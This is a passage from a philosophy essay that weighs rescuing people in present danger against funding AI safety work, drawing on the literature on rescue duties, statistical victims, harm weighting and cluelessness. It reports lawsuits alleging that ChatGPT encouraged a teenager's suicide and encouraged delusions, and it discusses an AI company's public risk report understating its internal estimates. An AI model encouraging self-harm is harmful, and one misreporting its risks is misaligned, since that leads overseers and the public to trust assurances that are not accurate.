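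Buchak has also argued that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used her theory to argue that such caution could count against preventing human extinction. A sufficiently cautious longtermist might prefer that humanity die out rather than risk the worst outcome, a far future with an enormous amount of misery. The argument is much weaker if we consider only people alive now. Unless AI could do something worse to them than kill them, caution on their behalf favours preventing the catastrophe.

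## Rescue from present danger and prevention of future threats

Probability aside, option A appeals partly because the person near you is in trouble today, while any AI catastrophe lies in the future. To see whether timing matters in itself, we can hold the probabilities and numbers equal. Suppose you have one dose of an antidote that works only today, and you will never get another. Without it, a woman who has swallowed one poison will certainly die tonight, and a man who has swallowed a slower one will certainly die in ten years.

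Many people would give it to the woman without hesitation. But if both are 30 and would live to 80 if saved, she stands to lose 50 years and he stands to lose 40, which favours her for a reason unrelated to urgency. If the man is 20 instead, each stands to lose 50 years, and it is much less clear that she has the stronger claim. He may also spend ten years dreading his death, which, if anything, strengthens his claim.

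In real life it usually makes sense to deal with the earlier danger first, because you may find another way to help with the later one. A surgeon who has time for two patients and operates on the more urgent one first isn't treating the other's life as worth less. This reason no longer applies when today is the last chance to help either of them.

### Four features of an emergency

At the pond, death is imminent, the victim is near, nobody else can help, and you know who the victim is, if only in the sense that you can pick them out. Philosophers call such people identified victims and contrast them with statistical victims, whose deaths we can predict without knowing who will die. Other cases often have only some of the pond's four features.

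| Case | Imminent | Near | Known victim | Only you can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the pond | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Swimmer you spot through a drone's camera | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Swimmer off a crowded beach | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Man who took the slow poison | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Child a malaria net would save | often | no | no | no |

Anyone who thinks rescue is special needs to say which of these features, or which combination, makes it so.

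### Rescue as a duty of justice

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political theorist David Miller argues that justice requires someone who directly encounters a person in serious danger to rescue them, if they can do so without much sacrifice. The victim has a right to be rescued, and other people may enforce that right. For example, if you can't swim and a strong swimmer beside you is just watching someone drown, you may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to make them help.

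Miller imagines a passer-by hurrying to catch the weekly plane to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. On the way, he sees a child drowning. Miller thinks the passer-by must save the child, even if more people will certainly die because he missed the plane.

Miller agrees that distance has no moral significance in itself, but thinks three things that usually come with closeness are morally significant. First, the victim depends entirely on the person who happens to be there. Second, the two meet, perhaps exchanging a look or a few words, and turning away after that would be appalling. Third, because we claim some control over the space around our bodies, we should accept some responsibility for what happens to people within it.

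Each of these explanations fits some rescues badly. The swimmer on the drone's camera depends entirely on an operator who may be miles away, and Miller allows that the duty might extend to such cases. Our stranger under the collapsed wall is unconscious and so does not meet anyone. A swimmer a hundred yards out is well beyond anyone's personal space, though Miller replies that this space can expand, since someone who is being stalked may demand that the stalker stay out of sight.

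He also argues that a duty to help everyone you could save with a modest sacrifice might severely limit your freedom, whereas you will rarely find yourself beside someone drowning. That is a good reason to limit what morality demands over a lifetime. But it doesn't explain why the passer-by must miss his plane, since he has freely chosen to run the relief operation.

When several people could carry out a rescue, Miller gives the duty to the group, which must divide the work fairly. Suppose five people on a beach can each save one of five swimmers, and four walk away. The fifth may have a humanitarian duty to save the others too, but those swimmers couldn't complain of being wronged if the fifth stopped at one. Miller therefore denies that we can simply extend the duty of rescue to global poverty, where millions of people could help and the main question is who is responsible. The same seems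 true of AI risk. On his account, potential donors still have reasons of beneficence to give, perhaps strong ones, but no particular person can demand their $6,000 as a right.

### When nobody else can help

Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, bases the duty on being the only person who can help. In one example, you pass a drowning child while taking money to the post office. The money must go out today to save ten people from starvation, and if you stop, the post office will close before you get there. Bauhn thinks you must stop, because only you can save the child, while somebody else might still send the money. But if the ten also depended entirely on you, you should save the ten.

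Miller's passer-by is in that position, because the relief operation will stall without him. Bauhn's principle apparently implies that he should go to the plane, while Miller's implies that he should go into the water.

The probability that your help will make a difference already accounts for much of what Bauhn cares about. If there is a 30% chance that somebody else will send the money in time, your letter saves seven people in expectation instead of ten, which is still more than the one child. If that chance is 95%, your letter saves only half a person in expectation, and you should stop for the child. Once you have allowed for what other people will do, it is hard to see why being the only possible rescuer should give you a further reason to help.

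Bauhn also recognises duties that come from relationships. If the child's parents, a lifeguard and the person who pushed the child in are all standing by the pond, they should act before you do. But if they all refuse and you can save the child with little sacrifice, you must do it. Bauhn thinks this holds even when you have already done your fair share, because only the sacrifice required of you limits your duty. This makes it harder for someone considering work on AI safety to say that the danger is the companies' problem.

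### Changing one feature at a time

Pummer argues in *The Rules of Rescue* that neither distance, nor salience, nor being the only possible rescuer makes a moral difference between saving a child from a pond and giving to charity. We can test this with pairs of cases that differ in just one feature. Suppose one button lowers a ladder to a child in a pool beside you, and another lowers one to a child in a pool overseas. If you can press only one, it seems arbitrary to say you must choose the nearer child. A child who thrashes and screams is more salient than one who sinks quietly, but has no stronger claim to your help. And a child surrounded by bystanders who will certainly do nothing needs you as much as a child only you could save.

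These pairs don't rule out that the features matter in combination, and Miller's account depends on several of them normally occurring together. But someone who relies on the combination still has to explain what it adds.

Pummer applies his conclusion to a choice between spending $6,000 to save one person from a pond and giving it to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $3,000. He holds that, if nothing else is relevant, you must give to the charity and save two people, even if that means walking past the person in the pond. A reviewer of the book disagrees and expects many readers will too, which is awkward for a theory that relies so heavily on common intuitions.

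Even if Pummer is right about malaria, his view does not require anyone to choose option C over option A. He thinks you may save the one person, and perhaps must, when there is very little chance of saving the larger number. So a donor can agree with him that distance and salience are irrelevant and still decline to fund AI safety because the donation will almost certainly save nobody.

*The new problem of distance in morality* (Kamm 2004) describes the usual question as whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are physically near. But a threat can also be near you while its victims are far away. Bauhn quotes an earlier paper by Kamm on the idea that we have greater obligations to take care of what is near us, including "threats that will cause harm at a distance". If that is right, an engineer working beside a dangerous AI system could count as near to people on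 another continent, while a donor in the next town would not.

### Trapped miners and the rule of rescue

Countries will spend huge sums to rescue trapped miners but refuse to pay for safety measures that would save more miners' lives. The legal philosopher Charles Fried discussed this contrast in 1970. Some defend the rescue spending as a way to express how much we value human life, but Fried thought it odd to express this by saving fewer lives than we could.

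In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named this kind of response the rule of rescue. It includes a tendency to put identified victims first, even when the same money would do more for others. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) notes that people often give more to save one identified victim than to save a greater number of statistical ones, and think they have a stronger obligation to save the identified victim.

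*Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) describes an example from health care in Oregon. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, refused to cover a bone marrow transplant. Despite widespread outrage, the state legislature decided to extend basic health care to many more people instead of paying for very expensive procedures for a few.

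Rulli and Millum argue that no plausible account of "identifiable" can justify the rule. You don't have to know who the person is, because you must save even a child you have never met. Being able to see and pick out the person isn't enough, because visitors to Calcutta can pick out malnourished children in the street, and most people regard helping them as charity. Rulli and Millum conclude that an identifiable victim is just one whose need is salient, and that salience reflects our psychology and gives no moral reason to favour anyone.

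The Calcutta example is weaker than the rest of the argument. It shows that people don't consistently treat nearby, visible need as creating a duty, but perhaps they should, as Singer would say about the children in the street.

Another possible defence of favouring identified victims is that you wrong the child if you leave them in the pond, but perhaps wrong nobody if you don't give to charity. The philosopher Caspar Hare asks in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) whether people who don't give can take consolation in the thought that nobody is worse off as a result.

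Suppose two sailors are drowning, and you could launch an automatic lifeboat that would rescue one of them at random. You don't launch it, and both drown. Neither sailor could say that launching the lifeboat would have saved him, because the random selection never happened. Yet you have plainly done something terrible, and each could complain that you denied him an even chance of living. A charity's possible beneficiaries could make the same kind of complaint, though their chances are usually much smaller.

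### Before and after the roof falls

Deciding whether to rescue one miner is different from deciding how a mine should spend its safety budget. Suppose a mine employs 1,000 people and has $10 million. It can keep the money to dig out one miner who will be trapped at some point, or it can buy roof supports that will prevent five other deaths. If nobody knows who will be in danger, the rescue fund gives each miner a 0.1% chance of being saved and the supports give each a 0.5% chance, so every miner has reason to prefer the supports.

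Suppose the roof falls before the mine's managers have spent the money, and Tom is trapped. Digging will certainly save him. The supports would still save five of the others, but would raise each one's chance of survival by only about half a percentage point. If we compare people's claims one at a time, Tom's is now far stronger. But if the managers always reason this way after an accident, they may never buy the supports, and more miners will die.

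You could feel bound to dig for Tom and still vote for supports at the next budget meeting. Keeping a rescue fund does have a real benefit, since miners might work with less fear if they know the company will always come for them. But that benefit would have to be very large to outweigh the four extra lives that the supports save. If the supports saved only one life, every miner would have the same chance of survival under either policy, and you could reasonably choose the fund for the reassurance it gives.

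Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers a contractualist reason to favour Tom. Contractualists have to justify their choices to actual people, so Zameska gives priority to definite standpoints, which we know belong to actual people, over indefinite ones, which may belong to nobody. We know there is a man under the rock, but if another collapse might never happen, the standpoint of the miner it would kill may belong to nobody. This seems to favour Tom only while the later death is uncertain, however, because the standpoint of the man who took the slow poison is as definite as Tom's.

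Rulli and Millum replace the rule of rescue for public institutions with a more limited duty. An institution should give priority to people in serious need when it can help them at relatively low cost, but it must also be fair to everyone else with a claim on its resources. They imagine malaria researchers in Mali who discover that a participant has a severe heart defect that no hospital there can treat. The researchers may not have to pay for an airlift, but they can still push for improvements in Mali's health system so that later patients don't depend on visiting scientists to fly them out.

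### Treatment and prevention

Governments face a similar choice when the same drugs can treat people with HIV and protect people who don't have it. Macklin and Cowan, in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, argue that treatment should come first when money is short. Johann Frick, who has also written about this choice, defends ex ante contractualism. On that view, a patient who will die without the drugs has a much stronger claim than someone whose risk of infection they would only slightly reduce.

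This argument depends on how much the drugs improve each person's chances, not on urgency. Treatment usually improves a person's chances more than prevention does. But suppose doctors knew that one particular healthy person would certainly catch the virus and die without preventive drugs. If that person stood to lose as much as the patient, the ex ante view would treat their claims as equally strong, even though only the patient is already ill.

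The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that a measure can do a great deal for a population while doing very little for any one member of it. Imagine that 100 people each have a 20% risk of a fatal heart attack and a million others each have a 0.1% risk. Halving the risk saves ten lives in the first group and 500 in the second. Yet each person's risk falls by ten percentage points in the small group and by only a twentieth of a point in the large one.

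John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, sees this as a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He argues that ex ante contractualism fits many of our intuitions about such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. A health service that always prioritized the people most at risk could neglect blood pressure and sanitation for years, even though each year's decision might look reasonable.

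### Chatbot harms now and catastrophe later

Several families have sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has already done. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself accuse the company of releasing an unsafe product that encouraged his suicide. Other families allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions. OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025.

Suppose a friend shows you a conversation in which a chatbot is encouraging her to kill herself. She is in front of you, and you may be the only person who knows. You have a duty to stay with her and get help, and leaving for a meeting about AI safety would be seriously wrong. Nearly every view in this debate, including Pummer's, supports this duty, because you can very probably help her and missing one meeting will almost certainly change nothing.

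A donor's $6,000 can't undo the harms that the families allege, but it might pay for better safeguards or for crisis counsellors who will answer next month's calls. These would protect people whom nobody can yet identify, so the choice between funding them and funding work against a later catastrophe is usually a choice between two kinds of prevention.

There may still be good reasons to choose the chatbot work. Suppose $6,000 has a one-in-four chance of preventing a suicide. That saves only a quarter of a life in expectation, compared with eight for option C, but it has a much better chance of saving anyone. Someone who discounts tiny improvements in people's chances can therefore prefer the chatbot work without claiming that present victims matter more.

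AI companies have less freedom to choose between rescuing people now and preventing future threats. A company that creates a danger has a special responsibility to the people it endangers, like the person in Bauhn's example who pushed the child into the pond. If the allegations against OpenAI are true, its research on catastrophic risk doesn't excuse neglecting its users. Protecting users well today also wouldn't excuse any AI company for being reckless about a later catastrophe.

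Governments also need a policy that doesn't depend on there already being victims. For many dangers, they can learn from early cases and protect people who come later, for example by requiring new safeguards after a handful of deaths. But nobody could do that after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

The contrast between present and future victims also weakens if the catastrophe could come soon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If that happened in five years, a 15-year-old whom a counsellor saves from suicide today would die at 20. Assuming a normal lifespan of 80 years, the child would lose 65 years of life to suicide or 60 to the catastrophe, so the two deaths would be almost equally bad for them.

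We can also identify the potential victims. With malaria nets, we can be fairly sure some children will die but can't say which. With a catastrophe that kills everyone, we know exactly who would die, including the 15-year-old and the friend with the chatbot, but not whether it will happen. Because these people already exist, we don't face the puzzle of what we owe to people whose existence depends on our choices.

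If an AI catastrophe may be only a few years away, it is hard to justify favoring present victims because their danger is imminent or because we know who they are. A much better reason is that a donor can make only a small difference to the risk of catastrophe. An earlier date could even make that difference smaller, because a safety technique that takes eight years to develop is no use against a catastrophe that comes in five.

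## When an effort to reduce the danger may increase it

In the examples so far, the worst outcome of giving $6,000 to AI safety was that the money achieved nothing. But an effort to reduce a danger can also increase it. If the wall that fell on the stranger is still unstable, digging might free them or bring the rest of the wall down on them.

A simple consequentialist subtracts the chance that digging brings down the wall from the chance that it saves someone. Non-consequentialists usually hold that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so they count the risk of bringing down the wall more heavily against digging than the risk of digging in vain.

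Common-law courts make a similar distinction. Someone who starts a rescue that the law didn't require must take reasonable care, and may be liable if their carelessness leaves the victim worse off. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a high tide had broken a sea wall and flooded a farm. The board had the power to repair the wall but no duty to, and it worked so badly that a two-week job took 178 days. The House of Lords held that the board owed the farmer nothing because it had not added to the damage done by the sea. If its workers had carelessly flooded a dry field, the farmer would have had a much better case. A careful rescuer whose attempt goes wrong is generally not liable.

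### How much more harm done should count

Suppose your $6,000 has a two-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one. In expectation, the money saves 16 lives and causes 8 deaths, a net gain of 8 lives, the same as the original option C.

Now let W be the number of times more a death you cause counts than a death you prevent. The reason to give, measured in lives, is

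16 − 8W

If W is 1, your reason to give is worth 8 lives. If W is 1.5, it is worth 4, and if W is 2, it is worth nothing. Above 2, you have a reason not to give. A whole career might make the chances of preventing and of causing a catastrophe both a thousand times larger, but that wouldn't change whether you have a reason to do the work. You have one only if the work is more than W times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

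There is some reason to make W quite large. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss a case from Philippa Foot in which you are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and can get there in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must stop. If that verdict comes from weighing deaths, W is more than five. MacAskill and Mogensen credit Shelly Kagan with noticing that the difference between doing and allowing harm can't explain the verdict alone, since driving on would actively benefit the five. The explanation also requires that reasons against harming people be stronger than reasons to benefit them. This second claim is the one that matters to our donor, whose gift might harm people or benefit them.

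### Operations that can kill

A weight that large seems to rule out ordinary medicine. Suppose an unconscious patient has a 30% chance of dying. Out of every 100 such patients, an operation would save 20 who would otherwise have died and kill 10 who would otherwise have recovered. The operation lowers the patient's risk of death to 20%, so the surgeon should operate if there is no better treatment. Yet the odds are two to one, the same as in the donor case. If W is 2, the surgeon has no reason to operate, and if W is 6, operating is seriously wrong.

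The natural reply is that the extra weight protects people from being harmed for someone else's benefit, and nobody else benefits from this patient's risk. The donation looks similar. The catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so the donation endangers the same people it protects, and it raises each person's chance of survival by one in a billion.

MacAskill and Mogensen deny that improving everybody's prospects is enough to remove the constraint against harming. They borrow a case from Frances Kamm in which a town can buy an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances, but buying it still seems wrong. That judgment seems right, but the ambulance kills a pedestrian so that its patients can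 live. If a safety project backfires and kills everyone, nobody survives because someone else was killed. You can therefore object to the ambulance and still allow both the operation and the donation.

The donation is still harder to defend than the operation, because nobody can ask 8 billion people for consent the way a surgeon can ask a patient who is awake. The donation may also not improve everyone's prospects. Suppose a project makes a catastrophe less likely overall but brings the dangerous period forward from 2045 to 2035. A woman of 75 who would probably have died before 2045 gets most of the added danger and little of the protection. A younger man with an incurable disease might gain from the same project if faster progress in AI leads to a cure in time. The woman can reasonably complain that the project endangers her for the benefit of others, and her complaint should get the extra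 weight.

### Harm that other people choose to do

A safety researcher rarely causes a catastrophe directly. More likely, the researcher publishes a technique and a company freely decides to use it to build a more dangerous system. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested that the constraint against doing harm might not cover harms that are remote from what we do and more directly the fault of someone else.

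MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader. A dictator wants to buy weapons to murder civilians. If you are the trader and refuse to sell, a competitor will supply them, so your refusal saves nobody. You should refuse anyway, and the obvious explanation is that selling the weapons would make you an active party to the murders, even though the dictator chooses to commit them.

The safety researcher is in a better position than the trader, who knows what the buyer intends. Most companies that adopt a new training technique want to sell useful software, and if the technique contributes to a catastrophe, that will probably be an accident. So there is a case for giving the harm less extra weight, but that only lowers W towards 1. The donor in our example must still subtract the 8 expected deaths, because those deaths are just as bad whoever made the last decision.

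The arms trader example also challenges a common defence of building powerful AI, which is that somebody else will do it anyway. If that doesn't excuse the trader, it probably doesn't excuse an AI company either. The company needs to argue that its involvement makes the outcome better.

### The paralysis argument

If you are responsible for harms that come about through other people's choices, you are responsible for very many harms. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this leads non-consequentialists to the absurd conclusion that we should do as little as possible.

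Driving to the shop for milk slightly delays other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that if you alter 700,000 person-days in any way, you have probably changed a conception. A different child is then born, who goes on to affect other people, and so on. Some of the people who exist because you bought milk will kill somebody in a car crash, and others will take the place of people who would have done so. Over time, the deaths you cause and the deaths you avert could each number in the hundreds, or many more.

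They compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get $1 for rolling. You have no idea which result is more likely. On standard non-consequentialist views, you mustn't roll, because neither the chance of saving someone nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing someone. If driving for milk is like rolling the dice, you should stay at home. Just as many people may die in unforeseeable ways if you stay, but you will only have allowed their deaths.

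This conclusion holds even if the weight W is well below two. Suppose an act will unforeseeably cause 100 deaths and avert 100 others, and W is 1.1. The balance is 100 − 110, or −10 lives, which is enough to forbid the act even if it also saves a child from a pond. MacAskill and Mogensen think saving a child has especially large unforeseen effects, because it leads to everything the child and the child's descendants will do. The constraint against harming would then forbid saving the child, which is the clearest case of a duty of easy rescue.

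The philosopher James Lenman thinks we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "unforeseeable" can't just mean "below some fixed probability", because a button with a tiny chance of killing one person would deserve more thought if it had the same chance of killing a million. This reply is more persuasive about the button than about the milk run, because with the button you know what might go wrong and whether pressing it raises or lowers the risk. A non-consequentialist can also say that the milk run lacks what made the ambulance case objectionable, which is that one person dies so that another can live.

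MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different solution. We can sometimes aim to improve the very long-term future, and the expected benefit of doing so might be large enough to overcome the extra weight given to harm. In the example above, that benefit would have to be worth more than 10 lives. Non-consequentialists could then act, but they would have to accept a much more demanding duty of beneficence than most of them want. AI safety work is an obvious candidate, provided we have good reason to think it makes a catastrophe less likely.

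### Safety work that speeds AI up

A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT. The technique gave developers more control over their models, but it also helped start a commercial race. Other researchers might soon have developed it anyway, so it is hard to say how much the safety researchers sped up that race.

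People worried about AI can also found companies that compete to build it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends this strategy, in which a careful company publishes its safety methods and attracts staff and customers who care about safety, so that rivals have to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He claims that a company run this way can leave the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist, which is the right comparison. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

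METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that by the autumn of 2026 the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall pace, since they still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

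These figures measure how much AI is speeding up a company founded to make AI safer, not how much safety work has sped up AI. Measuring that would require knowing how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, whose researchers might otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. But the figures show that Anthropic could now do a lot of harm by getting the balance wrong. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, if Anthropic's existence brings dangerous AI forward by three months, it raises the risk by a quarter of a point, or 20 million expected deaths. To make up for this, its good influence must lower the risk by more than a quarter of a point, or by more than half a point if W is 2.

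METR's study also shows how trying to inform the public about risk might itself speed up AI development. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions may well have been prudent, but they were also convenient for a company with competitors, and they make the conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

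Many people reject Amodei's case. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. In November the Center for AI Safety led a public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). Those listed include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Niko Kolodny, R. Jay Wallace and Peter Railton.

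The signatories call on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". A non-consequentialist might mean that it is wrong for the company to impose such a risk on everyone, even if the company is correct that doing so would make the world slightly safer. But the signatories range from campaigners for a pause to Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, so they can hardly all have the same objection. We can't tell from the statement or Coxon's resignation whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the overall risk. Amodei's story about recruits doesn't settle that either. It shows only that rivals respond to pressure, and they may also respond to Anthropic's more powerful models.

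### False reassurance

Help can also do harm by keeping other help away. In *Zelenko v Gimbel Bros* (1935), a woman fell ill in a New York department store. The staff took her to the infirmary and kept her there for six hours without medical care. The court held that the store could be liable, because if the staff had left her alone, a bystander would have called an ambulance.

AI safety work could do something similar if it convinces governments that companies have the danger under control. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's best guess was slightly under two. Anthropic suspected this guess was too high, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated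 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is only mild evidence of false reassurance. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and the public learned about it because Anthropic let METR see the private report. A donor worried about false reassurance could reasonably fund outside evaluators like METR, as long as governments don't treat their reviews as a reason to stop looking.

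### When you can't tell which way the effect goes

So far, we have assumed that the donor knows the chance of doing harm. A real donor may have no idea whether a project is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or to cause one.

In the 2016 article *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the effects of an act. When you drive to the shop for milk, you have no more reason to expect unforeseen deaths than unforeseen rescues, so you can plausibly treat them as cancelling out. In other cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, you have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Much AI safety work seems to be of this second kind, since the same technique might make a model easier to control and help its developer build the next one sooner.

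Perhaps you should assume that unforeseen effects will be bad. Persson and Savulescu, in *On the prospects of longtermism*, argue that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. They conclude that accidents are more likely to make things worse than better, especially with advanced technology. But this assumes that the accident disrupts something that works well, such as a body or an ecosystem. If AI development is already heading for a catastrophe, an accident that disrupts it might save lives. So the argument supports caution only if you think things will go fairly well without your intervention.

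Andreas Mogensen has explored what follows if our evidence doesn't support any precise probabilities. On one permissive rule, you may choose an option unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities your evidence allows. Suppose your evidence allows that a donation could do anything from lowering the risk of catastrophe by two in a billion to raising it by one in a billion. In expectation, the donation then does anything from saving 16 lives to losing 8. Option A, which saves one person near you, is better than the donation on some of these probabilities and worse on others, so you may choose either. You may also keep the money, since the donation might do more harm than good, so you no longer have a duty to make that particular gift. If harm done counts double, the range is from 16 lives saved to the equivalent of 16 lost, which makes the donation look worse but doesn't rule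 it out.

Cluelessness may also undermine a duty to provide surer aid. Although A will certainly save someone, it has unknown long-run effects too. The person you save may have children, who may do great good or great harm, and Greaves points out that even malaria nets could affect population size in ways that might be good or bad for other people. Mogensen argues that, on the permissive rule, we may be unable to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. If that is right, cluelessness is as much a problem for nets as for AI safety.

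Nobody thinks you may leave a child to drown in a pond because the child's great-grandchildren might start a war. The child has a claim to your help, and you can't tell whether the rescue would eventually cause a war or prevent one. If you set aside the effects you can't assess, saving the child is still clearly good. But if you can't tell whether an AI safety project would do more good than harm, setting aside the effects you can't assess leaves nothing in its favour, because they include the benefit you hoped for. This is a good reason to prefer surer aid, but only while the project's overall effect remains unknown.

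It may be worth paying to find out whether a project would lower or raise the risk. Suppose you have $6,000 to fund one project. Half of the projects you might fund would lower the risk by three in a billion, and the other half would raise it by two in a billion. If you pick one at random, you save 4 lives in expectation, but if harm done counts double, the balance is −4 and you shouldn't give. Now suppose you could learn for certain from a $1,000 review which kind a project is. If it would lower the risk, you fund it with the remaining $5,000 and save 20 lives in expectation. If not, you give the $5,000 to the malaria charity and save about 1.7. On average, you save about 11 lives without adding to the danger.

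A real review would make mistakes. With these numbers and harm still counting double, it would have to be right at least 62% of the time to be worth paying for. If it were right 60% of the time, you would do better to give the whole $6,000 to the malaria charity at the start.

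## Whether high stakes remove the freedom to choose whom to help

If a reliable review convinces you that an AI safety project would lower the risk of catastrophe, you have a reason to fund it, but you may still be free to support something else. Suppose Ruth gives $6,000 every winter to a homeless shelter in her town, and each gift, like option A, saves one person who would otherwise have died of cold. She believes the same money would save eight people in expectation through option C, but she has never given to AI safety. Both gifts would cost her the same amount, so she can't defend her choice by pointing to the sacrifice and has to say that it is up to her whom she helps.

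### Two pictures of beneficence

On one view of beneficence, people always have a requiring reason to do more good, and they may do less only to avoid a greater sacrifice. If requiring reasons grow in proportion to expected lives saved, Ruth's reason to choose C has a strength of 8 and her reason to choose the shelter has a strength of 1. Since both gifts cost the same, giving to the shelter would be wrong.

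On the other view, Ruth must do a lot to help other people over her life, but she decides which people and causes. She doesn't need a permitting reason strong enough to outweigh the other seven lives, because she has no duty to save as many people as she can.

The two views differ most clearly when doing more good costs the giver nothing. Suppose Ruth's bank offers to give $6,000 of its own money to whichever charity she picks from a list. If beneficence is unlimited, she must pick the one she thinks will do the most good, but if it is limited, she may pick the shelter again.

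### What Kant left open

People who think the duty is limited often appeal to Kant. He imagines a man who decides never to help anyone, and argues that the man can't consistently want everyone to live that way, since he will sometimes need help himself. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, points out that this argument rules out a policy of never helping but leaves open many policies between that and always helping as much as possible.

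On the strict, or rigorist, reading of Kant, you may pass up a chance to help only because of another duty. Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend this reading. In Kleingeld's example, a student may stop helping people while she studies for exams, because she also has a duty to develop her talents. But she may have to stop studying to help an injured hiker. On the latitudinal reading, which Galvin defends, you may sometimes pass up a chance to help just to do something you enjoy.

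Both sides rely on the same passage. Kant writes that ethics leaves us some free choice about how to act and how much to do. He adds that this permits us only to limit one duty by another, as when love of your parents limits love of your neighbours in general, and not to make exceptions to the maxim, the policy a person acts on. Kleingeld and Timmermann conclude that only another duty can excuse you from helping. Galvin thinks Kant is only giving an example of how someone can help less without abandoning the policy of helping. He notes that if another duty is weightier, you are required to follow it, not merely permitted to.

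Galvin's reading fits better with what Kant says elsewhere, including that beneficence has "a latitude for doing more or less" and that failing to fulfil an imperfect duty is a vice only when someone makes a principle of not fulfilling it. But his reading does not easily explain the word "only" in the disputed sentence.

The question in Ruth's case is whether she may choose a less effective way to help, since she isn't neglecting other people to enjoy herself. Timmermann says a donor may choose between Oxfam and Brot für die Welt, a German aid charity, because both are effective. This freedom requires the two to be equally good means to the same end, so it apparently wouldn't let Ruth choose the shelter if C does eight times as much good. On Galvin's reading, she may do less good than she could, within limits. He thinks someone who helps only the people they care about has given up the general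 duty, and that a $5 cheque from Elon Musk to Oxfam would hardly count as beneficence.

### Ross and Wiggins on personal duties

W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, criticised utilitarians for overlooking "the highly personal character of duty". If you have promised to repay a friend, you owe the money to that friend, even if a stranger would benefit slightly more from it. But Ross described beneficence as a general duty to promote what is good. David Wiggins argued that beneficence is also personal. Richard Yetter Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes the main passages.

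For Wiggins, a beneficent person helps someone or supports a cause because that is worth doing in itself, not to increase the total good in the world. He thinks most of our duties to help come from our history, who we are, who needs the help, and which goals we have already adopted, such as promoting music or education. If Ruth slept at the shelter when she was 19, his account fits her giving very well.

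Chappell agrees that we should care about particular people rather than a total. But he thinks someone who cares equally about each person will still take the numbers into account. If you can save either one stranger or eight others, you can choose the eight for the sake of each of them, without thinking about the sum.

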